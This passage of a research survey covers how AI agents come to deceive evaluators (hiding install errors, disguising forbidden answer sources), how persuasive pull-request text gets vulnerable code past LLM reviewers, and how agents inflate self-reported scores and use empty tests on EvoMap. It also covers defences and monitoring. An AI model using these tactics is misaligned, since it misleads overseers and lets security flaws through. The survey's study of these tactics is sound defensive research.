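E⁺ is the amount of overestimation and E⁻ the amount of underestimation. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. Write J and J_obs for the averages of G and G_obs over the runs a policy produces, and put a bar over E for its average. The paper compares a policy π with a reference policy, here the truly best one, π*:

- **Deceptive inflation:** Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π*) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π*). The agent looks better and the evaluator overestimates it more, as when it hides a fault.
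- **Overjustification:** Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π*) and J(π) < J(π*). The evaluator underestimates the agent less, but the agent has sacrificed real value, as when it spends effort on looking good.

Two examples from the paper show how training can favour each. In the first, an agent has installed graphics drivers, worth 1 point, and tries to add CUDA, a software toolkit that needs them. The attempt succeeds half the time. Success adds 10 points, failure subtracts 5, and hiding the error message after a failure subtracts 1 more. If the log contains no message about CUDA, the evaluator treats a hidden failure (a total of −5) and no attempt (a total of 1) as equally likely, so it values the run at their average, −2.

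In the second example, the agent has installed Python and can add NumPy, a numerical library. Counting from that point, success is worth 5 points and failure −1, again with even odds. A quiet installation leaves no message when it succeeds. A detailed log would prove the success, but the user dislikes the clutter, which lowers the score by 1 point. The evaluator is suspicious and sees only a 10 per cent chance that silence means success, so it values silence at 0.5.

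| Choice | True average (J) | Average the evaluator perceives (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA, errors shown | ½(11) + ½(−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| CUDA, errors hidden | ½(11) + ½(−5) = 3.0 | ½(11) + ½(−2) = 4.5 |
| NumPy, quiet | ½(5) + ½(−1) = 2.0 | ½(0.5) + ½(−1) = −0.25 |
| NumPy, detailed log | ½(4) + ½(−1) = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| NumPy, no attempt | 0 | 0.5 |

Training on the evaluator's feedback favours hiding the CUDA errors, which is deceptive inflation because it raises the average overestimation from 0 to 1.5. For NumPy, it favours the detailed log, which is overjustification because it removes an average underestimation of 2.25 but loses half a point of real value.

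More suspicion would fix the first problem if the evaluator put the chance of a hidden failure above five in six, but it would not fix the second, which suspicion caused. Simply trusting the agent would not fix the second problem either. If the evaluator assumed a 90 per cent chance that silence meant success, it would value no attempt at 4.5, and the agent would learn to skip the installation.

The paper proves that at least one of these faults must appear whenever training selects a policy that looks better than the truly best one but is worse, provided that each state always produces the same observation. The reason is a short piece of bookkeeping:

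J_obs = J + Ē⁺ − Ē⁻

If J_obs rises while J falls, then either overestimation has increased or underestimation has decreased.

The ten runs in which altered tests passed a wrong solution resemble deceptive inflation, although they did not result from training on the judge. The reports in Gomez's study informed the developer without the loss that overjustification requires. When agents had both the tool and the policy, neither the solution rate nor the cost per run got detectably worse.

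### Later extensions and tests

One possible remedy is to give the training algorithm information about what the evaluator can see and is likely to believe. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases, and the agent learned the best action in three. In the fourth, the CUDA example, it still learned to hide errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the algorithm cannot infer from the feedback how the evaluator would value the two cases separately.

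Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, made the remedy more realistic by having the evaluator hold beliefs about a few features of a run, such as whether a robot hand grasped a ball, instead of about every possible sequence of events. In this theoretical work too, some ambiguity remains unless the evaluator's beliefs cover enough combinations of features.

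Neither model includes an agent that describes its own work. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent that answers a question, such as whether some code is correct, and learns from an evaluator's feedback. If the evaluator's mistakes follow a pattern the agent can learn, every sufficiently capable agent ends up giving the answer the evaluator believes, even when it is false.

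Experiments with language models have since produced the predicted gap between apparent and real performance. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), agents moved around a simple grid where a supervisor punished them for taking a forbidden shortcut but was sometimes absent. A 14-billion-parameter model earned an observed reward of about 40, but its true reward was about 25.

In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave search agents access to a forbidden source of correct answers. Training on outcomes alone raised its use from under 1 per cent of runs to nearly 100 per cent in all three models tested. The agents passed off what they found there as the results of ordinary web searches in only 5 to 15 per cent of runs. They mostly had no need to disguise the source, because the reward did not depend on how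 they had found the answer.

Li and colleagues then added a monitor that read the full trajectory. It had to quote evidence for each violation it reported, and a separate verifier checked the quotation and the reasoning before penalising the agent. Forbidden use fell to zero when the monitor was trained alongside the agent, but remained at 25 to 97 per cent, depending on the model, when an untrained monitor had the same access.

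## Descriptions and commit messages in automated code review

A coding agent usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposal to merge edits into a project's shared code. The central part of a pull request is the diff, a list of the lines added and removed. Software computes the diff from the files, so a contributor can change it only by changing the code. The contributor also writes a title, a description, a name for the branch that holds the edits, and a commit message, which is a note saved with the edits. Any of these can misdescribe the code. The stated author may also be false, because most developers do not sign their commits and a contributor can give someone else's name.

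Review tools based on language models read descriptions and commit messages together with the code. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how the open-source tool PR-Agent puts the title, branch name and description in the same message as the diff and asks the model for a verdict in that call. CodeRabbit, a commercial service, also includes comments and the verdicts of other scanners.

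In the notation used earlier, the diff belongs to o, and the contributor's accompanying text belongs to e. Researchers can therefore keep the code fixed, change only its description, and see whether the verdict changes. The reviewer also sees the flawed code, whereas the judge in Gomez's study never received the edited test files. If the reviewer flags a vulnerability under one description and passes the same code under another, the difference cannot be due to missing evidence.

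### Telling the reviewer that the code is safe

In *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*, Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) first tested the effect of a bare assertion. They took 247 vulnerable files and 250 repaired ones from CrossVuln, a collection of publicly recorded vulnerabilities in open-source projects and their fixes. The flaws were cross-site scripting, SQL injection, out-of-bounds memory reads and out-of-bounds memory writes. The median file was 707 lines long, and the median fix changed only five lines.

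The first version of the study tested four models on every file under five prompts. One prompt was neutral, two suggested that the code had a bug, and two suggested that it had none. Each pair had a weak and a strong version, and the strong version named the type of vulnerability. The table compares results on the vulnerable files under the neutral prompt and the prompt that strongly suggested the code had no bug.

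| Model | Flagged, neutral | Flagged, told it was safe | Real flaw named, neutral | Real flaw named, told it was safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 31.2% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 19.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 32.8% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 40.5% | 36.8% |

The study's main result, a fall in detection of 16 to 93 percentage points, comes from the first pair of columns, which count every verdict of "vulnerable". For the second pair, the researchers checked the verdicts by hand and counted only those that identified the flaw the project later fixed. By that count, DeepSeek V3's detection rate fell by less than 4 points instead of 43, because most of the warnings it dropped were about something else. Under the neutral prompt, all the models except Claude 3.5 Haiku flagged almost everything, and GPT-4o-mini flagged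 96.8 per cent of the repaired files too. A warning given for the wrong reason can still delay a dangerous change long enough for someone to look at it, so the first pair of columns matters if the reviewer decides what gets merged.

Mitropoulos and colleagues also report that assertions of safety did far more harm than assertions of danger. For GPT-4o-mini, assertions of safety lowered detection on vulnerable files by 93.5 points, while assertions of danger raised false alarms on repaired files by 0.8 points. However, a false alarm rate of 96.8 per cent can hardly rise further, so the contrast is weak evidence that assertions of safety influence that model more. The comparison also omits how the models judged repaired files when told the files were safe. Without that figure, it is hard to tell whether the assertion made the models worse at seeing flaws or only less likely to flag any file.

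### Authors, incentives and earlier checks

Shahriar and colleagues tested 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and 435 harmless counterparts from the PrimeVul dataset, along with 970 Python and 1,242 Java samples, all vulnerable, from the CleanVul dataset. In the neutral prompt, they asked only whether the code was safe or vulnerable. In each of the other prompts, they added one kind of context: who had written the code, how the task was framed, or what an earlier check had found. Each kind had a reassuring and an alarming version.

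Their summary figure for each kind of context is a relative gap, where R is the share of vulnerable samples that a model flags:

susceptibility = |R_alarming − R_reassuring| ÷ R_neutral

Averaged over the eight models, the gap between the two opposing prompts was 33.2 per cent for framing, 23.5 per cent for earlier results and 18.4 per cent for authorship. The drop from the neutral prompt can be smaller. LLaMA 3.3, for example, flagged 52 per cent of the vulnerable C and C++ functions under the neutral prompt, 69 per cent when told that an earlier analysis had found the code vulnerable, and 28 per cent when told that it had found the code safe. The gap is 41 points, but reassurance lowered detection by 24.

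Only reassuring statements are useful to a contributor who wants a change approved. The next table shows the share of vulnerable C and C++ functions that each model flagged when given no context, a statement about the benefits of avoiding false alarms, or a false claim that an automated analysis had marked the code safe.

| Model | Neutral | Benefits of avoiding false alarms | Earlier analysis found it safe |
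|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 91% | 54% | 82% |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 52% | 11% | 28% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33% | 21% | 20% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 39% | 17% | 21% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 82% | 51% | 85% |
| GPT 5.2 | 90% | 69% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 53% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 74% | 88% |

The statement about false alarms was true of software development and made no claim about the code under review, yet it lowered detection in all eight models, by 25 points on average. The false claim about an earlier analysis lowered detection by about 9 points on average, but did not lower it in GPT 5.2 or Mistral. A vaguer claim, that the code had passed its pre-merge checks, generally had a smaller effect, although it lowered detection by 9 points in Mistral. Attributing the code to a distinguished security engineer lowered detection in four open-weight models and raised it by 10 points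 in Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Persuasive framing and false claims need different defences. The project's own build system records whether a scan ran and what it found, so a review tool can take the result from there and disregard the contributor's version. Persuasive framing can be true, such as a remark about the harm delays cause, and then no record can refute it. The tool has to withhold such remarks from the model that decides the verdict, or use a model that gives them no weight.

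With every kind of context, detection and false alarms rose and fell together. Across all the C and C++ comparisons, a one-point change in the share of vulnerable functions flagged came with a 0.99-point change in the share of harmless functions flagged. The context changed how readily the models raised an alarm, but left them about as poor as before at telling vulnerable code from harmless code. Cai and colleagues found much the same when they showed judges explanations for answers about pictures.

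Letting context influence a review can be reasonable when the project's maintainers supply it, because they are entitled to decide how cautious their reviewer should be. A reviewer who learns that false alarms cause problems should demand more evidence before raising one, and a failed scan is a good reason for suspicion. This defence is much weaker when the text comes from the person whose code is under review. Shahriar and colleagues also answer it by pointing out that reassuring context does not remove a vulnerability, and that models given alarming context often reported a nonexistent flaw to match it. Praise for the author led GPT 5.2 to suspect nine vulnerable functions it had previously passed, but it correctly identified the flaw in only two.

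### Specific claims about the code

A contributor can also make a false claim about a particular line, for example that the program checks an index before using it. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied such claims in the notes that a code-analysis program passes to a language model. They compared each false note with a true note about the same operation in the same function, so the presence of a note could not explain the difference in their effects.

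Falsely telling models that a missing safeguard was present significantly lowered their detection of vulnerable functions in five of eleven configurations, by 11 to 19 points. Falsely telling them that an existing safeguard was missing never significantly lowered their accuracy on repaired functions and sometimes raised it. Models tended to look for the safeguard and find it when told it was missing, but to repeat the claim without checking when told it was present.

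This result qualifies the finding that context merely makes a model more or less likely to flag code. False assurances pushed verdicts towards "safe" more strongly than false alarms pushed them towards "vulnerable", whereas a general change in the model's readiness to flag code would have made the two effects about equal. The model could check Liu and Gao's claims against the code, which it could not do with an author's reputation, but whether it did so depended on the claim's content. It could usually refute both kinds of false claim. When the researchers gave DeepSeek's chat model each claim in a separate request and asked it to check, it refuted 76 per cent of the false assurances and 79 per cent of the false alarms. During the ordinary audits, it had disputed the notes in 28 per cent of its answers to false assurances and 80 per cent of its answers to false alarms.

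### From prompts to pull requests

In the experiments with neutral prompts, the misleading text was part of the review request. Both teams then moved it into fields the contributor controls.

Shahriar and colleagues tested three kinds of misleading metadata in a local simulation of a review tool: the forged identity of a well-known maintainer, a remark about false alarms in the description, and false reports of successful scans in the commit message. They took the vulnerable functions that each model had flagged without any metadata and counted how many it called safe once the metadata was added. The remark alone reversed 25 per cent of these verdicts for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 92 per cent for DeepSeek V3.1, with the other models in between. The false scan results reversed 6 to 67 per cent, and fewer than the remark did in every model. All three devices together reversed 97 per cent for LLaMA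 3.3, 33 per cent for GPT 5.2 and 16 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, for which the combination worked less well than any of the three alone. The experiment had no control with honest metadata, so the figures include any verdicts that would have changed on a second reading or in response to a harmless description.

To test actual products, Mitropoulos and colleagues first made 34 pull requests that undid security fixes and presented each one as a security improvement. They chose vulnerabilities that all four models had missed when told the code was safe. GitHub Copilot, using a GPT-4 model, recommended approving six, gave mixed advice on six and objected to the other 22.

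For a harder test, the researchers took 17 past vulnerabilities from ten open-source projects that use Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code as an automatic reviewer. They ran each project's own review instructions on an isolated copy. An attacking agent undid the security fix, wrote the accompanying text and, if the reviewer objected, revised the description to address the objections. A later version of the study allowed up to ten revisions and added 16 vulnerabilities, with CodeRabbit as the reviewer. The two tools eventually accepted 32 of the 33 changes. They had accepted only four without persuasive text, so the text reversed the outcome in at least 28 cases.

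A reviewer that explains its objections helps an attacker answer them. In 17 of the 33 cases, the reviewer rejected the first draft and accepted a later one. When the researchers instead generated ten new drafts for each of those 17 cases without showing the attacker any feedback, Claude Code accepted 13 of 90 and CodeRabbit accepted 3 of 80. None of the accepted drafts passed all five repeat reviews.

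The highest figure from each team is 97 per cent, but the two figures measure different things. For LLaMA 3.3, it is the share of previously flagged functions that one fixed set of misleading text got past the model. For Claude Code and CodeRabbit, it is the share of pull requests that got through after repeated attempts. The most comparable result is the change in detection, relative to a neutral prompt, when a model was told that the code was safe. Detection fell by 16 to 93 points in one study, while in the other the change ranged from a 24-point fall to a slight rise. The models, claims and code samples still differ. Under the neutral prompts, DeepSeek V3 flagged 97 per cent of the vulnerable files in the first study, and DeepSeek V3.1 flagged 33 per cent of the vulnerable C and C++ functions in the second. Because those starting points are so far apart, the sizes of the falls cannot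 show which wording was more effective.

### Removing the text or asking the model to ignore it

The easiest remedy is to tell the AI reviewer to ignore the metadata. This worked for Copilot, which then rejected all 12 changes it had previously approved or wavered on. However, Mitropoulos and colleagues repeated the review only for those 12 cases, so some of the improvement could be due to chance.

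In the simulation by Shahriar and colleagues, the same remedy gave uneven results. Their stronger instruction listed the untrustworthy fields and warned that the contributor might have written them to mislead. It cut the success rate of the combined attack from 45 to 6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 33 to 9 per cent for GPT 5.2. The rate fell only from 93 to 88 per cent for LLaMA 4 Maverick, and it rose from 16 to 25 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. PR-Agent already uses this type of remedy, telling its model that descriptions and commit messages may be unreliable but leaving them in the prompt.

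Removing the text works better, provided the tool removes all of it. In their revised study, Mitropoulos and colleagues removed progressively more of the attacker's text and counted how many of the dangerous pull requests each reviewer still accepted.

| Text removed | Claude Code, of 17 | CodeRabbit, of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 15 |
| Description | 5 | 11 |
| Description and commit message | 1 | 4 |
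| Description and code comments | 1 | 4 |
| Description, commit message and code comments | 1 | 3 |
| No persuasive text to begin with | 1 | 3 |

CodeRabbit still accepted 11 changes without the description, because the commit message and code comments contained the same argument. Comments are hard to classify because they appear in the diff but don't affect what the program does, and a contributor can write anything in them. A tool that treats the whole diff as independent evidence therefore still relies partly on the contributor's claims about the change.

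Removing descriptions has a drawback, because honest ones are useful. *LAURA* (2025), which presents a system for writing review comments, gives the model a pull request's title and body because they explain the purpose of a change. Without that explanation, a reviewer may be unable to tell a deliberate change in behaviour from a mistake. The tests of removal used only dangerous changes, so they don't show how many sound ones a reviewer would reject for lack of an explanation. Liu and Gao did measure a similar drawback with their analysis notes. Deleting every assurance lowered detection by 10 points when the notes were true, and did not improve it when the assurances were false.

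Shahriar and colleagues propose an untested compromise. The tool would withhold the description and commit message when judging whether the code is secure, then restore them to judge whether the code does what its author intended. Those two fields carried the strongest attacks, but they are also the most useful to an honest contributor. The author's name and the branch name, which are the easiest to give up, generally carried the weakest attacks.

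Another possibility is to keep the claims but check them first. Liu and Gao had a model test each note against the code in a separate request, then gave the auditing model the confirmed notes and a list of those that the code contradicted. On 141 vulnerable functions with false assurances, this raised the detection rate of DeepSeek's chat model from 54 to 66 per cent, with no loss when the notes were true. For a second model, Qwen-plus, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance. An instruction to treat assurances as unverified produced a gain of 18 points in an early trial, but only a statistically insignificant 8 points on new code. Checking claims one by one would catch a false statement about a safeguard, but it would not stop a true remark about the cost of delays from influencing the auditing model.

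### When a coding agent writes its own description

The contributor in these attacks is hostile and knows the code is dangerous. A coding agent working for the project normally means no harm, but it fills in the same fields, and the reviewer reads them in the same prompt. A confident description written in good faith could make the reviewer less likely to flag dangerous code, just as a dishonest one does.

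Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents and found a serious mismatch between the agent's description and the code in 406, or 1.7 per cent. The rate ranged from 0.4 per cent for Devin to 8.7 per cent for GitHub Copilot. The study identified mismatches with an automatic score that compares, among other things, the kinds of file a description mentions with the kinds that changed. On 600 pull requests labelled by people, the score detected only 55 per cent of the clear mismatches, and about a quarter of its warnings were mistaken, so the true rate is uncertain.

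The researchers then sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by type. Of these, 45 per cent claimed changes that the agent had not made, and another 22 per cent left out significant changes. Such an omission could be more dangerous than a false claim, since a reviewer who searches the diff for a promised change will notice that it is missing, but may have no reason to look closely at an edit the description never mentions.

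There is no sign that these errors helped the agents. Projects accepted 28 per cent of the pull requests with serious mismatches and 80 per cent of the rest. Much of the difference comes from Copilot, which submitted 234 of the mismatched requests and had only about eight accepted. Without Copilot, the rates are roughly 62 and 82 per cent. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and leftover template text, which suggests that some of these agents submitted unfinished work. Their data cover what projects accepted and do not isolate how a language-model reviewer would respond to the same descriptions.

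Forged identities and deliberately restored vulnerabilities are specific to attacks, but the cycle of objection and revision can also occur in ordinary development, when a project lets its coding agent read the reviewer's comments, edit the pull request and resubmit it. If the agent can get approval by rewriting only the description, it has the same opportunity that the attackers used in 17 of the 33 cases. The project can prevent this by requiring a code change before a second security review, or by running that review without the description.

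## Self-reported quality scores in networks of agents

On some platforms, a formula rather than a language model scores agents' work, and the agents supply most of the numbers that go into it. One such platform is EvoMap, where agents earn credits by publishing solutions for other agents to reuse. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behind EvoMap*, collected nearly 1.6 million published items and the records of 128,054 agents between 11 February and 30 March 2026.

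Almost all the items are Genes or Capsules. A Gene describes a strategy for a type of problem and lists the tests a solution must pass. A Capsule holds a particular solution, such as a patch that stops a program from timing out. An agent develops and tests both on its own machine, then uploads them to a central registry called the Hub. The Hub rejects near-duplicates, scores the rest, and shows an item to other agents only after promoting it.

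Each promotion earns the publisher 20 credits. EvoMap's documentation page *Reputation System* gives 2 credits as an example of what an average agent pays to publish. Since the Hub promoted 75 per cent of items, an agent could profit by publishing things that nobody used. Ninety-eight per cent of the items were never downloaded by other agents, and a tenth of the agents published 82 per cent of the promoted items. In an online community, one operator described farming credits with two AI systems, one to claim tasks and generate solutions and the other to review and publish them.

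### The score and its weights

EvoMap calls its score the GDI and publishes the formula:

GDI = 0.35 I + 0.30 U + 0.20 S + 0.15 F

The GDI and its four components range from 0 to 100 here. I is intrinsic quality, which the Hub calculates mostly from figures the agent reports. U measures how often other agents download the item and use it successfully, S reflects their votes and reviews, and F is freshness, which declines while an item goes unused.

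An item needs a GDI of at least 25 to be promoted. EvoMap's *Evolution Mechanism* lists further conditions, including an intrinsic score of at least 40, a reported confidence of at least 0.5 and at least one reported success. An agent can meet the last two by reporting high enough numbers.

Ye and colleagues checked the formula by regression, looking for the weights that best reproduced the scores the Hub had assigned:

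GDI ≈ 0.35 I + 0.29 U + 0.17 S + 0.10 F − 1.38

This version accounts for 99.5 per cent of the variation in scores, but it is weak evidence that EvoMap departs from its published weights. A regression can estimate a component's weight only if the component varies. Ninety-nine per cent of the items had no votes and 73 per cent were less than 30 days old, so S and F varied little, as the researchers acknowledge. EvoMap calculates both a cautious lower estimate of the GDI and an average. The estimated weights could also have been distorted if the regression combined one version of the total with the other version of its components.

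Intrinsic quality has a weight of 0.35 in both versions. It dominates in practice because the other components rarely distinguish one item from another. Two Capsules published on the same day, with no downloads or votes, differ mainly in what their publishers reported about them.

### Five figures from the agent

The intrinsic score is the average of six numbers, each scaled from 0 to 1. The sixth is the publisher's reputation, and the agent reports the other five:

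- **Confidence** is the agent's estimate that the solution works.
- **Success streak** is the number of consecutive successful runs. The published formula divides it by 10 and gives no extra credit above that.
- **Blast radius** is the number of files changed multiplied by the number of lines changed. Smaller edits score higher.
- **Triggers** are the conditions under which another agent should use the solution. The score rises with their number, up to five.
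- **Summary length** is the number of characters in the description, up to 200.

Some of these are poor measures of quality even when the agent reports them honestly. A long summary can be vague, and a correct repair may need many lines. The Hub also cannot confirm the size of an edit, because it doesn't require agents to upload the history of their changes.

Reputation is harder to forge, but it depends partly on the same figures. According to EvoMap, an agent's reputation rises with the share of its items that the Hub promotes and with their average GDI. An agent that inflates its early scores can therefore raise its reputation, which is a component of its later scores. One part of the reputation formula makes this harder because it counts reported confidence only for items that other agents have used.

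Ye and colleagues tested the effect of each field by uploading Capsules with content from the abstracts of academic papers. A newly registered agent published each configuration, and they repeated each one 30 times. They ran two kinds of ablation, changing one field at a time to see how much it mattered. In the first, they set every field to its best value according to the formula and then changed one to its worst. In the second, they held the other fields at typical values and moved one from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the values agents on the platform had reported.

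| Field | Points lost at the worst value | Points gained from 25th to 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Blast radius | 4.2 | Not reported |
| Triggers | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Summary length | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Success streak | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Confidence | 2.4 | 0.3 |

The rankings differ because agents' reports vary more in some fields than in others. Half of all reported confidence values lie between 0.89 and 0.97, so a typical difference in confidence hardly affects the GDI. Reported streaks range from 1 at the 25th percentile to 13 at the 75th, so a typical difference in streak affects it much more.

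Setting all five fields to their worst values caused a loss of 16.3 points, far more than any single change did. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that the fields' effects compound one another. However, the five separate losses add up to 15.7 points, about what a simple average would produce.

### How much manipulation is worth

The Capsules averaged 38.6 with what the researchers called median metadata and 40.2 with optimal metadata, which moved them from the 65th to the 75th percentile of promoted Capsules.

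That gain of 1.6 points makes no difference to promotion, because 38.6 is already well above the threshold of 25. Only the worst-case metadata, at 23.9, fell below it. An agent whose true figures were that poor could cross the threshold by lying, but an agent with typical figures doesn't need to. The threshold is also easy to meet. In all these configurations, the components other than intrinsic quality contributed about 17.5 points, probably mostly for freshness, since the items were new. An intrinsic score of about 21 out of 100 would then be enough to reach 25, so EvoMap's separate requirement of 40 is the stricter test.

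The 1.6-point gain could matter more in competitions for bounties, which are rewards for solving a posted task. It is half the gap between the median GDI of winning entries (38.7) and that of losing ones (35.5). But the GDI is only one factor in choosing a winner, alongside an evaluation by Google's Gemini model, the entry's execution history and votes. A higher GDI also may not have caused the wins, since better solutions may both score higher and win more often.

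The 1.6-point figure may understate what an agent could gain. The median metadata included a success streak of 323, but the second ablation gives the median streak as 4. With a streak of 4 and the other fields unchanged, the GDI was 35.4. Switching from there to the optimal metadata adds 4.8 points, which is more than the gap between winning and losing bounties.

Raising the number of triggers in the median metadata from three to five gave a GDI of 40.3, slightly above the score for the supposedly optimal metadata. The researchers had set the optimal streak to 10 because the published formula gives no credit beyond that, but the Hub appears to have given credit for longer streaks.

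According to EvoMap's documentation, the Hub counts self-reported values at 65 per cent for an agent with the starting reputation of 50, and in full from a reputation of 70. Established agents may therefore gain more than new ones from the same change in metadata. Without the discount, the published formula makes the change from median to optimal metadata worth 4.8 points, three times what the new agents gained.

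In the test's most damaging result, abstracts of academic papers with ordinary-looking metadata scored higher than about two-thirds of promoted Capsules, even though the abstracts solve none of the problems that Capsules are for. In the notation used earlier, almost all the differences between new items' scores came from e, and the Hub had no o to show whether a solution worked.

None of this establishes how many agents inflated their figures. Only six promoted Capsules matched the full optimal profile. They averaged a GDI of 43.5 and three downloads, but six cases are too few to show that the metadata attracted the downloads. An agent could also exaggerate without matching that profile, and this would not be visible in the data.

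### Tests that could not fail

EvoMap's other safeguard is the list of tests in each Gene. An agent is supposed to run them before publishing a solution, and other agents can run them again later. The agent that publishes the Gene writes the tests.

Ye and colleagues found that 66.0 per cent of Genes had no tests. Another 18.2 per cent had only trivial tests that pass whether or not the solution works, such as printing a word like "ok" or checking which version of a program is installed. The paper's abstract combines the two groups and describes them as the 84 per cent of approved assets that passed on vacuous tests, although most of them had no tests.

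The researchers identified trivial tests in two stages. They first searched for known patterns, which caught 16.0 per cent of Genes. They then ran the remaining tests in an isolated environment that did not contain the solution, where a meaningful test should fail. Tests in a further 2.2 per cent of Genes still passed. That left 15.8 per cent of Genes, which is an upper limit on the share with real tests, since a test can depend on a file without checking that the file does anything useful.

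According to the paper, agents learn to bypass the requirement. The data are also consistent with agents leaving an optional field blank, or with software filling it with a placeholder. Either way, writing careful tests did little to raise an agent's intrinsic score, which has no term for tests.

Ye and colleagues suggest checking file changes through Git, the software that records a project's history, and running the tests independently. The Git check would address false reports of blast radius, the field whose worst value deducted the most points. EvoMap's client program already calculates blast radius with Git, but on the publisher's machine. The Hub would have to run the check itself, using a history that the publisher cannot rewrite.

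EvoMap has since adopted a form of independent execution. EvoMap's *Releases* records that an optional validator role was added on 18 April 2026, after the study's data collection ended. EvoMap's *Evolver* (2026), the guide to the client program, now lists the role as on by default. Agents in this role receive uploads from the Hub, run the publisher's test commands in an isolated environment and report whether they passed. This should catch a publisher that claims to have passed a real test it never ran, but a test that only prints "ok" will pass for every validator.

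A security filter in the same program allows only certain kinds of command, which protects the validator's computer but does not make the tests meaningful. The researchers' second stage suggests a stronger requirement, that a test should fail without the solution and pass with it. That would exclude most empty tests, although a publisher could still write one that checks only whether a file exists.

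### When random choice does better

EvoMap's GDI mixes reported figures with other evidence. A router, the program that decides which agent gets a task, might instead rely on a single quality score that each agent reports about itself. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) examines what happens when a router always picks the agent with the highest self-reported score.

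Let qᵢ be agent i's true quality and bᵢ the amount by which it exaggerates. The router picks the agent with the largest qᵢ + bᵢ. Suppose one agent has a true quality of 0.90 and reports it honestly, while another has a true quality of 0.50 and claims 0.95. The router sends every task to the second agent and gets an average quality of 0.50, whereas choosing at random would average 0.70. If the second agent had claimed only 0.80, the router would have chosen correctly every time.

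Exaggeration does harm when it changes the ranking of the agents. If every agent added the same amount to its score, the router would still find the best one. The router does worse than chance only when the agent with the highest claimed score is below average, which requires weak agents to exaggerate considerably more than good ones.

Prakash's main simulation meets that condition by design. It has ten agents with true qualities between 0.45 and 0.95. Three of them overstate their quality by 0.35 to 0.45, enough to put them above all the honest agents, and the other seven report theirs accurately to within 0.02. Each routing method handled 100 tasks.

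| Routing method | Average quality | Share of tasks sent to exaggerating agents |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.68 | 25% |
| Highest self-claimed score | 0.55 | 100% |
| Highest "attested" score | 0.95 | 0% |

The attested scores in the simulation are the true qualities. The last row therefore shows how well a router with perfect information would do, but not whether a real attestation service could supply that information.

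The result depends on how many agents exaggerate and by how much. Prakash varied the share of dishonest agents from 10 to 70 per cent, the size of the exaggeration from about 0.1 to 0.5, and the number of agents from 5 to 20. Routing by self-claimed scores did worse than chance in 10 of the 36 combinations, mostly those where at least 30 per cent of agents exaggerated by a medium or large amount. The abstract says the paradox "emerges reliably when dishonest delegates are present", but every combination included dishonest agents, and self-claimed scores did no worse than chance in 26 of them.

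A small test with real models adds little. The three agents were Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, and a second copy of Haiku restricted to answers of one or two sentences. The restricted copy claimed the highest quality, so it received all ten tasks under self-claimed routing. Claude Sonnet judged the answers on a scale of 1 to 10 and gave these an average of 8.90, compared with 9.30 under random routing. With only ten tasks, the gap of 0.4 could be due to chance or to the judge's preference for longer answers. Sonnet also judged its own answers, and routing every task to it scored 9.30, the same as random routing.

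Prakash's proposed remedy is to attach a label to each quality score that states where it came from. There are four types of claim:

| Type of claim | Who establishes the score |
|---|---|
| Self-claimed | The agent, with no outside check |
| Runtime-observed | The system that assigns the tasks, from the agent's recent performance |
| Issuer-attested | A trusted third party, which gives its identity and the date |
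| Externally benchmarked | An outside service, using a standard set of tasks |

A router could then ignore self-claimed scores or give them less weight. Prakash adds that a score should apply only to the skill measured, since an agent with a benchmark result for writing code may have no evidence for its other abilities. Prakash also says that an old score may no longer be accurate after a model update.

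The labels help only if agents cannot choose them freely. Prakash's software includes a field for the type of claim but no signature system to back it up, so an agent could mark its own estimate as externally benchmarked. Even a signed score could be wrong. Runtime-observed scores avoid this problem when the router can tell whether a task succeeded. If the router relies on the agent's closing report to find out, the agent can inflate those scores too.

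### A market for lemons

A sensible router would stop trusting self-reported scores once it noticed that they were unreliable. If it then chose agents at random, it would escape the provenance paradox. But according to *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026), the agents' quality would still deteriorate, because nobody would reward the good ones.

The argument comes from George Akerlof's 1970 paper on markets in which sellers know more about quality than buyers. Buyers who can't tell good used cars from defective ones ("lemons") will pay only an average price, and owners of good cars may not sell at that price. As they leave, the average quality falls, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw.

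In Mittal's version, the goods are agents' services. Suppose half the agents complete tasks correctly 92 per cent of the time and the other half 55 per cent of the time, and all of them can publish the same description for free. A caller that knows only these proportions should expect any agent to succeed 73.5 per cent of the time, and will treat them all the same. An agent that spends money on better models and testing gets the same work and pay as one that doesn't, so the spending leaves it worse off. If every agent therefore stops spending, reliability falls to 55 per cent.

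Mittal proves that free, unverifiable claims cannot separate reliable agents from unreliable ones in equilibrium. If one description earned more trust, unreliable agents would copy it until it no longer meant anything. The closely bunched confidence reports on EvoMap look somewhat like this, although the bunching could also arise because agents publish only the solutions they are sure of.

Verification can restore the difference if it costs an unreliable agent enough. Let g be what such an agent gains when callers mistake it for a reliable one, and c the extra cost it must bear to keep up the pretence, through failed checks, lost reputation or forfeited deposits. If a reliable agent can pass the checks for free, the two kinds separate when

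c > g

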